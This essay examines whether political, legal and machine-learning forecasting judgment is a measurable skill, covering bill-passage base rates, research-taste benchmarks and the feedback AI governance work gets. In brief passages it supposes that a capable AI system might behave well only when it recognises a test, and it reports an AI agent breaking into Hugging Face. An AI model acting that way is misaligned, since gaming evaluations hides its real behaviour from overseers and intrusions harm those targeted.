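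Controversial cases can be predictable. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court releases many of its most disputed rulings, because the justices tended to divide along familiar lines. But relying on those divisions can also produce errors. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models on every case argued in the following term. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Much of their apparent skill at predicting votes came from patterns in which justices usually vote together.

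A good lawyer may spot such a technical way out, as the experts did in the judicial power cases. Nielson (2026) writes in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* that almost every case that term came out as most human observers had predicted, particularly after argument. But he wrote this after the term ended, so hindsight bias may have affected his view.

These studies mostly test how well people combine public information. The justices deliberate in secret, so even a former clerk rarely knows how they are leaning in a pending case. A legislative aide is in a better position, because members may tell her how they plan to vote.

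### What predicts whether a bill passes

Nay (2016) reports in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* that only 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015 became law, or about 3.6%. Someone who predicted that every bill would fail would be right about 96% of the time but would not identify any of the bills that passed. For bills, a forecaster's probabilities are therefore much more informative than the share of correct answers.

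Nay trained his models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one. When a bill had just been introduced, its context, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted its outcome better than its text did. When the models used the latest version of the bill and the latest facts about its context, the text predicted better. Legislators have little reason to keep rewriting a bill they expect to drop, so amended wording may be a sign of progress. Combining text and context always worked best.

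*How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) examines an earlier hurdle in state legislatures, whether a bill reaches action on the floor. The approximate figures below are calculated from the gains the paper reports as it adds information.

| Information in the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only which outcome is more common | 68% |
| Sponsors alone | 76% |
| Committees, including the sponsors' seats on them | 81% |
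| Committees and other facts about sponsors | 85% |
| All of these and the bill's text | 86% |

Adding sponsor information improves the model's accuracy by about 8 points when it has no other information, but by only 3.5 points when it already includes committee information. Much of a sponsor's power comes from sitting on the right committee. An aide who raises her estimate of a bill's chances for both an influential sponsor and a friendly committee may therefore be counting the same advantage twice.

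### Experts who know the players but misjudge the bargain

Bueno de Mesquita's game-theory model forecasts political decisions from three main facts about each player: what outcome they want, how much influence they could exert, and how much they care about the issue compared with the other matters they deal with. A later version adds how willing the player is to compromise. Specialists in the country or issue supply these facts, and the model simulates rounds of bargaining.

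A much simpler calculation illustrates why it could help to separate the facts from the forecast. Suppose a state is deciding how strict its AI audits should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The governor wants 80 and has an influence of 100, but gives the issue only 20% of her attention. The developers want 20 and have an influence of 60, but give it 90%. If we multiply influence by attention, the governor's weight is 20 and the developers' is 54, so the weighted average is

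(20 × 80 + 54 × 20) / (20 + 54) ≈ 36

An expert who knew all of this but considered only influence would misjudge the result, expecting about 58.

The main evidence comes from Stanley Feder, a former analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who compared the model's forecasts with those of the experts who had supplied its inputs. Bueno de Mesquita reports that both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts. When the two disagreed, the model was right.

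Kesten Green, a critic, concluded from Feder's results that the model and the experts did equally well. They did equally well at predicting the general direction of outcomes, but his conclusion omits their difference in precision, which can matter a great deal. For example, a lobbyist who correctly predicts that a legislature will require audits also needs to know whether the audits will cover five companies or five hundred.

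Tetlock raises a more serious objection. The model may have beaten the experts simply by pooling what they knew, since averaging forecasts usually improves them. Testing whether its theory of bargaining contributes anything would require comparing the model's forecasts with an average of the same experts' forecasts. Comparisons with rival models are mixed. Bueno de Mesquita's model did better in a 1994 test on European Union decisions, but alternatives did better in a larger test in 2006. He reports that his newer model beat those alternatives on the 2006 data, but the outcomes were already known by then.

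On either explanation, insiders seem to be better at knowing the players' positions than at predicting the outcome those positions will combine to produce. An office could ask its experts what each player wants and how strongly, then use a model, or at least an average, to turn the answers into a forecast.

### How often AI bills become law

An adviser forecasting whether an AI bill will pass a US state legislature can start from a base rate, though the rate depends on which bills she counts.

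| Source and year | Bills | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 | About 16% |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 | 20 | About 9% |

The 2025 total in the second row comes from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the 2024 figures come from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, both by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The third row uses Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Its 20 successes include bills that legislatures had passed but governors had not yet signed. The better starting point for a bill that would regulate developers is 9%, though for a federal bill the adviser should start closer to Nay's 3.6%.

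State lawmakers introduced even more AI bills in 2026, with more than 1,500 across 45 states according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). By the middle of the year, 29 states had enacted AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), but a count of states can't provide a base rate for bills. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of bills doubled while the number of new laws grew by about half, so the success rate fell. If the 2026 sessions produced the same 144 laws as in 2025, the rate would be just under 10%. A forecaster could reasonably use 10% until a full count of enactments is available.

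These rates cover a single year. Most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so a bill that stalled in 2025 could often still pass in 2026. An adviser estimating whether a bill will ever become law therefore needs a higher figure.

### How far inside knowledge should move the estimate

A bill has to pass several hurdles, and inside knowledge matters most when it concerns a hurdle that is still ahead and that many bills fail to clear. Suppose that 40% of AI bills get through committee, 70% of those pass the first chamber, 50% of those pass the second, and the governor signs 86% of the bills that reach her desk. These figures are invented, but they multiply to 12%, the actual rate for 2025:

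0.40 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.86 ≈ 0.12

Suppose an insider learns one thing for certain. Assume for simplicity that the legislature never overrides a veto and that the governor's decision doesn't depend on the earlier votes.

| What the insider learns | Estimate before the committee votes | Estimate once both chambers have passed the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 86% |
| The committee will approve the bill | 30% | 86% |
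| The governor will sign it | 14% | 100% |
| The governor will veto it | 0% | 0% |

Early in the session, hearing from a friend in the governor's office that the governor likes the bill should raise the adviser's estimate of its chances by only two percentage points, because most bills die before a governor sees them. News that the governor will certainly veto the bill is decisive at any stage, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Averaged over many new bills, always knowing what the committee will do would improve the adviser's Brier score by about 0.022, roughly nine times as much as always knowing what the governor will do.

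Real tips are less reliable. Suppose the adviser's contact predicts committee approval for 80% of the bills that do get approved, but also for 30% of those that don't. When he predicts approval, the chance of approval rises from 40% to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64%, and the chance that the bill becomes law rises from 12% to 19%. If the adviser treats his tip as certain, she will put the bill's chance of becoming law at 30%.

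A bill's progress is public, and forecasters should use it before they look for inside information. For example, on 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) listed two California bills on children's safety with companion chatbots. One had passed the Assembly and the other the Senate. In the invented figures, a bill that has passed one chamber has a 43% chance of becoming law. Anyone who had read the tracker would have been better informed than an insider who knew the sponsors well but still started from 12%.

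### Knowledge that adds only confidence

Some inside knowledge is accurate but adds little because the forecaster has already accounted for it. For example, an insider may know that a sponsor is determined to pass her bill, but most sponsors are determined and most of their bills fail. Familiarity with legislators or justices also adds little when anybody could predict their votes. In the Supreme Court study, the experts were most accurate about these predictable justices, which did little to help them predict the outcome.

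Insiders who know about political pressure can also overestimate its effects because the story is convincing. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to consider withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. An adviser who had heard about the order in advance might have lowered her estimates for every state AI bill. Tech Policy Press judges that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws, but did not dramatically reduce the number of laws. The adviser would probably have been wrong about most of the order's effects, even though she knew it was coming.

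Specific facts about a remaining hurdle are more useful, particularly if they aren't public. For example, a committee chair may have promised not to schedule a vote, or an undecided member may have traded her support for something else. In court cases, a technical point that lets the justices avoid the main dispute is similarly useful, though the insider's advantage there comes from understanding the documents rather than access to people.

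Nobody appears to have published scored forecasts on state AI bills, so it isn't known how much real advisers gain from such facts. A test would be feasible, since state legislators introduced over 1,500 AI bills in 2026 alone. On the invented figures, an adviser who always knew committees' decisions in advance would need to forecast roughly a hundred new bills before her advantage over the base rate clearly exceeded chance. An adviser whose tips were only sometimes right would need many more.

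## How far technical research taste has been shown to be a skill

People who doubt policy intuition often contrast it with the judgment of good machine-learning researchers, which they consider a proven skill. AI companies also depend on that judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which describes how far the AI developer has automated its own work, names research taste as an area where people still have an advantage over AI. The way to check such a claim is to record people's judgments and compare them with what happens, as Tetlock did with political experts.

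Research taste is judgment about which research problems, experiments and explanations to pursue. Suppose Priya, a machine-learning researcher, wonders whether a language model's internal activity looks different when its answers are false. She has to decide whether the question is worth six months of her time. If she goes ahead, she has to design experiments that can separate rival explanations, and tell whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. Some of these judgments come as excitement or suspicion, and she reasons out others from what she knows about how models work.

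Even if taste can be learned, a researcher will probably become good at designing experiments long before she becomes good at choosing projects. She can get an answer from a small experiment within days, but she may wait years to find out whether the project was worth choosing.

A researcher can also have good taste by one test and poor taste by another. Priya's colleagues may agree that her proposal is the best of those they considered, but her method may then perform worse than a simpler one. Or it may perform better, as she predicted, and be forgotten within a year because nobody needed it. Agreement with other experts, correct prediction of results and later importance therefore each need separate evidence.

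### Whether researchers agree about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers prefer the same research proposals. They had a language model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

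| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and the 68% covers only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. On most proposals, then, one safety researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

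To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest pairs of proposals. One researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, because one had otherwise appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, and based on 85 of them, they estimate that other researchers agreed 77% of the time. Keeping only the clearest pairs makes the researchers look more unanimous than they are. Tetlock did the reverse and left out questions on which experts all agreed.

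The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and guessing could explain the other 18 models' results. However, only the people had the benefit of discussion. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A reader there estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

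Agreement limits how accurate people can be, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability a, making their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, agreeing 53% of the time means each is right at most about 62% of the time. If they agree 77% of the time, each could be right 87% of the time or only 13%, because people who are usually wrong agree as often as people who are usually right. Independent errors are unlikely here, since the ten researchers were recruited from one fellowship programme and one research centre and have probably read many of the same papers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

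About 23% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions arose because researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment might settle these. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experimental result would resolve. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal.

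### Whether researchers can predict results

Experts' opinions of a proposal can change once someone has carried it out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In one, expert researchers rated ideas written by language models as more novel than ideas written by people. In the other, researchers carried out the ideas, and the models' advantage disappeared.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to predict which of two methods from published papers had scored better on a set of standard tests. One pair, for example, might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The researchers worked in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five were assigned to each of five topics, and about two-thirds of the 25 had published on their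 topic.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 34% and 63%, so the study can't rule out modest skill. It does rule out the high accuracy we might expect from people choosing between methods in their own field.

The best experts' scores give no sign that a few researchers have taste but are outnumbered by those who don't. Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and these five people together got 60% right. But if five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

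The test was harder than much of a researcher's real work. Both methods in a pair had been good enough to publish, so the experts had no hopeless ideas to reject. They read summaries for about nine minutes and had no code or early results. A researcher like Priya usually knows far more about the methods she is choosing between and can run a quick trial before committing to one.

The results were still partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, only seven more pairs than the experts' majority, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The result on the larger set leaves little doubt that useful cues exist. As in Tetlock's work on politics, experts failed to use regularities that a model could find. Wen and colleagues suspect one reason is that people favour mathematically complex ideas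 even when simpler ones work better.

More recent models find such cues without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. Across 269 changes, the best model got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. This shows that outcomes can be predicted, but Bansal and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions, so the study does not show whether researchers can do so.

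Quick feedback doesn't guarantee that people will learn to predict. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a web page to random groups of users and see which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of such tests, who judged 50 real ones. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. Strong confidence went with more agreement among the safety researchers, but here it was unrelated to accuracy. This evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where the cues may be weaker than in machine learning.

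### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next, which is different from predicting a single result. An experiment whose outcome everyone can foresee is easy to predict but usually not worth running. Kanke tested both abilities in six AI models. The models proposed 415 small experiments inspired by recent papers, estimated the probability that each would pass a set threshold, and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. Their probabilities were more accurate than a base rate, but there was no evidence that their top-ranked experiments were better choices than the ones they had written down first.

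*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that choosing experiments is a skill in its own right. In each of its eight tasks, a person or AI model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI programmer always writes and runs the code. A better score therefore comes from better experiments or better conclusions, not better code. Participants can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

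Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours when an expert needs 40 has a multiplier of 2. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts at each task. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

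Experimental taste in this sense is real and measurable, since some models consistently get more out of the same computing time than others. The evidence about people is thinner. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt as the human standard. They did not test novices for comparison, so their results don't show whether experience made the experts better. They also gave everyone the problem to solve and chose tasks with quick feedback, so the scores don't measure skill at choosing a project.

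Anthropic compared its researchers with models at 129 moments in real research work from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. It favored the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

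These figures don't show that models now have better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic says the comparison is not like for like. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with those two rates would win about 42% of the time, but nobody knows the true mix. The judge also knew how each session ended, so it may have shown the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people, treating a step that was sensible at the time as a detour only because it led nowhere.

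### Whether researchers can tell what will matter

A correct prediction about an unimportant experiment does little for a field. Researchers' ability to recognise important work is the hardest part of taste to test, and much of the evidence is again about agreement.

Peer reviewers decide which papers a conference should accept, partly by judging how much they matter. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 figure from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers agreed on 75.8% of decisions. Because most papers are rejected, even careless reviewers would often agree. If two panels each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of decisions (0.25² + 0.75²). If they agreed on 75.8%, each panel would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted (12.1% of all papers, out of the 25% accepted).

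Wen and colleagues compare this figure with their experts, who matched their own group's majority 75.1% of the time. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because each expert's vote helped form the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, only a little less often than the experts did.

Peer reviewers also have an easier task than someone choosing a project, because they can see the finished results. Their agreement about a completed paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have recognised its value at the start. It also doesn't show that the papers they like will matter later.

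Citations come closer to measuring later importance. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, on the theory that a paper that helps many others will gain them fast. This method has the advantage of not relying on anyone's opinion of the paper. But researchers also cite papers because they come from a famous laboratory or concern a fashionable topic, so someone who picks highly cited projects may only be good at following fashion.

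Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judge research ideas by the direction a whole field takes. They gave AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with human papers from 2026. For a human baseline, they scored the human papers against one another in the same way. The AI proposals scored only 18% of the human level on matching ideas. Models often took up the same problems and general methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches or research plans.

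An AI proposal that nobody else pursued might be a missed opportunity, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to rate AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which makes it less likely that the models had found important ideas everyone else had missed. But the experts were predicting success, and other studies give little reason to trust such predictions. The comparison also favored the human papers, because researchers had already carried out the work and could drop ideas that failed.

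Famous researchers who have made several important discoveries may have real taste, but luck can also produce some of these careers. Suppose 1,000 researchers each choose five projects, and every project has a 20% chance of becoming important, whoever chooses it. About 58 researchers will have at least three important projects, and they may get a reputation for taste. Success also brings money, computing power and talented students, which make the next success more likely. To show that repeated discoveries reflect taste, we would need to know which projects these researchers rejected and how those would have turned out. A policy adviser's record has the same gap, because it doesn't show what would have happened if she had worked on the bills she ignored.

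### How strong the evidence is for each part of taste

| Part of taste | Evidence that researchers have the skill |
|---|---|
| Judging proposals | Weak. Researchers agree well only on selected pairs, and agreement doesn't show who is right |
| Predicting which method will work better | Weak. Experts did no better than chance, but on a small and difficult test |
| Designing a series of experiments | Moderate. The skill clearly exists in AI models, but the study did not compare experts with novices |
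| Choosing between explanations | Indirect. It contributes to success in designing experiments, but has no separate score |
| Choosing projects that become important | Very weak. Reviewers' agreement, citations and reputations all have other explanations |

The evidence that people can predict outcomes skillfully is stronger in politics than in machine learning. The US intelligence community's tournament scored hundreds of people on 199 events and identified traits that went with accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues had 25 experts and 45 pairs. This may only mean that psychologists have studied political forecasters for longer. Machine-learning researchers may well have skills that nobody has measured properly, particularly with the experiments they run every week.

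Research groups could easily test whether research taste is a skill. Before each experiment, everyone involved could write down the probability that it will beat the existing method. A group that runs ten experiments a week would have about 500 results to score after a year. Until more groups do this, a researcher's reputation for taste deserves the same caution as a political adviser's reputation for judgment.

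## How much feedback AI governance work gives, compared with machine-learning research

A machine-learning group that writes down a forecast before each experiment can score hundreds of forecasts in a year. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that shape how companies develop and use AI, rarely get to score that many. But some governance tasks give better feedback than some research tasks.

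People learn more from a task when its cues are stable, the result comes soon, they get many trials, the result is clear, and they find out what the alternative would have done. The first five tasks in the table are governance tasks, and the other four are research tasks. In an ablation, a researcher removes one component of a model or its training and measures how performance changes. The entries are rough estimates because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

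| Task | Stability of cues | Time until the result | Trials a year | Clarity of the result | Does she learn what the alternative would have done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a vote | Fairly stable within one legislature | Days to months | Up to hundreds | Very clear | She doesn't need to |
| Drafting text that survives negotiation | Changes with the negotiators | Weeks to years | A few to dozens of clauses | Clear, though the reasons often aren't | Almost never |
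| Predicting how an agency implements a rule | Fairly stable until leaders or budgets change | One to three years | A few | Mostly clear | She doesn't need to |
| Predicting how developers respond to a rule | Weak, since there are few developers and their plans change | Months to years | A few | Mixed, since companies keep some responses secret | No, so she can't be sure what the rule caused |
| Judging whether a rule lowers catastrophic risk | Unknown | Decades, or never | Almost none | Very poor | No |
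| Debugging a training run | Fairly stable | Minutes to days | Hundreds | Clear | Yes, by running it again without the fix |
| Predicting an ablation | Fairly stable for similar models | Hours to days | About 200 | Clear, apart from random variation between runs | Yes, because the experiment compares both versions |
| Choosing a project | Weak | Months to years | One or two | Disputed | Only if another group takes up the rejected project |
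| Judging whether a safety method will hold for much stronger systems | Unknown | Once such systems exist | Almost none | Poor, since a hidden failure looks like success | No |

An aide who predicts votes gets far more feedback than a researcher who chooses projects. A researcher who chooses two projects a year will have made only sixty choices after thirty years, and her colleagues may still disagree about which were good.

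The clearest advantage of machine-learning research over governance work is that researchers can often test what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who suspects that a batch of bad data is spoiling a training run can retrain without it and compare the results. A policy drafter who softens a clause to keep ministers negotiating never sees how they would have responded to the stricter version. If the softer clause stays in the final text, she may conclude that it did so because she softened it, even if the stricter one would have stayed in too.

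In *The invisible side of AI governance*, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) describes helping to write the questions for the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme for AI companies that began at the G7. CeSIA got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. Anyone can check that the questions are there, but it is much harder to tell whether answering them makes a company safer.

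### Judging protection against a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Analysts can learn little about whether a rule prevents a rare disaster, even after many years. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without a rule and 1% a year with it. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is then 67% without the rule (0.98²⁰) and 82% with it (0.99²⁰). An analyst who was 50% confident at the start that the rule halves the risk should be only 55% confident after twenty years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened in the third year instead, her confidence should fall only to about a third, because some risk remains even if the rule works.

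A researcher who develops a method for keeping AI systems honest can test it on each new model, so she gets some feedback that a policy analyst lacks. But tests on today's models can't show whether the method would work on a much more capable system. Such a system might behave well only when it recognises a test, and its results would then be the same as an honest system's.

Holden Karnofsky, who spent years as a philanthropic funder and now works at Anthropic, doubts that people in either field can be confident they are helping. In a podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that a safety technique could give companies a false sense of security or draw people away from a better approach. He also argues that most policies either concentrate control over AI, which could help a small group seize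 power, or spread it more widely, which could make dangerous AI systems harder to contain.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the odds that a well-chosen project does more good than harm are closer to 60/40 or 51/49. Karnofsky answered "worse than 51/49", though he said people with narrower aims could be more confident. Wiblin thought 60/40 was reasonable for effects over the next few decades. Neither had a record of past projects to check these estimates against.

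### What the EU's duties for AI models have revealed so far

The EU's recent AI Act shows that people can see a rule has been adopted long before they can see its effect. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other services, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents and loss of control over AI.

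The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others had signed a voluntary code for showing compliance, but Meta had not.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the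 office can evaluate a model itself.

By mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI companies as the first test of enforcement. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

An analyst could have made several scorable forecasts in August 2025:

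- Will Meta sign the code within a year? (It did not.)
- Will the AI Office send a formal request within a month of gaining its powers? (It did.)
- Will at least 30 providers still lack a public training summary a year after the duty begins? (They did.)

Each answer came within about thirteen months. The answers test how well she understands the agency and the companies, but not whether the duties make a catastrophe less likely.

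She can't infer the effect from incidents either. In July 2026, an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. The duties already applied, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. Neither the break-in nor a summer without incidents could show whether the duties work, because she doesn't know how many incidents there would have been without them. The co-founder of CeSIA argues that the Act doesn't apply to models a company uses only internally, so the duties may not have covered the relevant activity. Comparing Europe with other regions wouldn't help much, because the same few developers supply most of the world.

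Fines will be hard to interpret too. If the Commission imposes few, the reason may be that companies are complying, or that the Commission is reluctant to provoke the United States. Soares notes that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine against Google under a different law.

### How many calls it takes to show skill

Suppose a ministry wants proof that an analyst is better than an ordinary colleague, who is right 60% of the time on the same questions. The analyst is in fact right 70% of the time. The standard formula for the number of independent calls the ministry needs is

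n = [1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 181

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so someone who is right exactly 60% of the time has a 5% chance of appearing to differ from the standard by luck. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the skilled analyst has an 80% chance of passing.

Over 180 calls, the ordinary colleague would average 108 correct, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. The ministry should ask for at least 121 correct, which is about two standard deviations above that average. The skilled analyst would average 126 and reach 121 about four times in five.

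Someone who makes five policy predictions a year would take 36 years to make 180, while a machine-learning researcher who predicts the results of four experiments a week would take 45 weeks. The number of predictions needed to show that someone beats the standard depends heavily on how much better than the standard they are.

| True accuracy, against a standard of 60% | Calls needed | At five a year | At four a week |
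|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | About 740 | 148 years | 3.6 years |
| 70% | About 180 | 36 years | 45 weeks |
| 80% | About 42 | 8 years | 11 weeks |

The 70% analyst, making five calls a year, would have only about a 30% chance of passing the test after ten years. Distinguishing Karnofsky's 51% from a coin toss would take almost 20,000 projects, even if every one ended in a clear verdict.

These figures assume that the calls are independent. If calls come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the analyst's five calls each year all concern the same bill and have a correlation of 0.5, she needs three times as many calls, which takes 108 years. Experiments can also be correlated, for example when one coding error affects a whole week's results. If the four experiments in each week have the same correlation of 0.5, the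 researcher needs 450 experiments, which takes a little over two years.

The standard for judging forecasts must also suit the questions. Nearly 90% of state AI bills fail in a given year, so an analyst who predicts 70% of the outcomes correctly does worse than someone who always predicts failure.

Proving skill to a ministry usually takes longer than acquiring it. A machine-learning researcher who fixes a training run often learns both why it failed and that her diagnosis was right. A policy aide can learn why a vote went wrong by asking the member who changed his mind. But people who can't prove what they have learned also have trouble telling when they have learned the wrong lesson.

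Few public records of AI forecasts contain close to 180 predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from eight editions. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its success rate is 48% if partly correct predictions count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. That nine-point difference, which comes only from the grading rule, is almost as large as the ministry's gap between ordinary and skilled judgment. At this pace, the report would take about 21 years in total to reach 180 graded predictions. Only six of those it had graded by July 2026 were about policy.

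Short records can also mislead people about their own ability. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's results in a series of tournaments. He came 2nd of 838 in the last quarter of 2023, 552nd of 709 in the next quarter and 17th of 1,002 in the one after. From any one of these results alone, he might have concluded that he was very good or very bad at forecasting.

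Broad strategic forecasts take even longer to settle. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a reader graded eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that expected AI with general human-level ability by 2027. After two years, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. That mistake matters for policy because a government can't control a model that anyone can download the way it can control one held by a single company.

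### Praise, meetings, citations and funding

Some governance work provides plenty of practice. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban superintelligent AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counts more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, or about two a week. She compares briefing to tennis, which people learn by playing rather than reading about it. With practice, she writes, an advocate begins to sense when a listener's attention is slipping and which examples work.

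Lawmakers' reactions during a meeting can be misleading. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) warns that lawmakers are usually polite and won't say that a meeting wasted their time. She therefore looks at whether they act, for example by introducing her to a colleague or publicly supporting her campaign. About one in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 agreed to support the campaign's statement, which mentions the risk of human extinction.

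The staffers and members of parliament who first saw the statement said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians eventually did. García Martínez now asks how large the sample is before she acts on feedback. If one lawmaker in three is willing to sign, the first five will all refuse 13% of the time, so five refusals aren't enough reason to end a campaign. Ten refusals in a row would happen less than 2% of the time.

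García Martínez also demands much more evidence before giving up messages she cares deeply about. Early opinions can be wrong, but this rule best protects the ideas she most wants to keep, much as Tetlock's experts protected their theories. A campaigner could follow the rule for years with a hopeless message. We can't tell from García Martínez's success how often this happens, because people whose campaigns failed have less reason to write about them.

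The later signatures are also weaker evidence of her skill than the early ones. Once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing her to colleagues, which made the next person easier to persuade. Her success rate could have risen even if her briefings hadn't improved.

The feedback ControlAI has received shows how well it persuades lawmakers. ControlAI reports that in little more than a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians, won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers and led to two debates in the House of Lords. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk that 11 members of parliament co-sponsored, some of them supporters of the campaign. A Labour member also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that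 such bills very rarely become law. Even if this one passed, ControlAI would still have to find out whether the ban made people safer.

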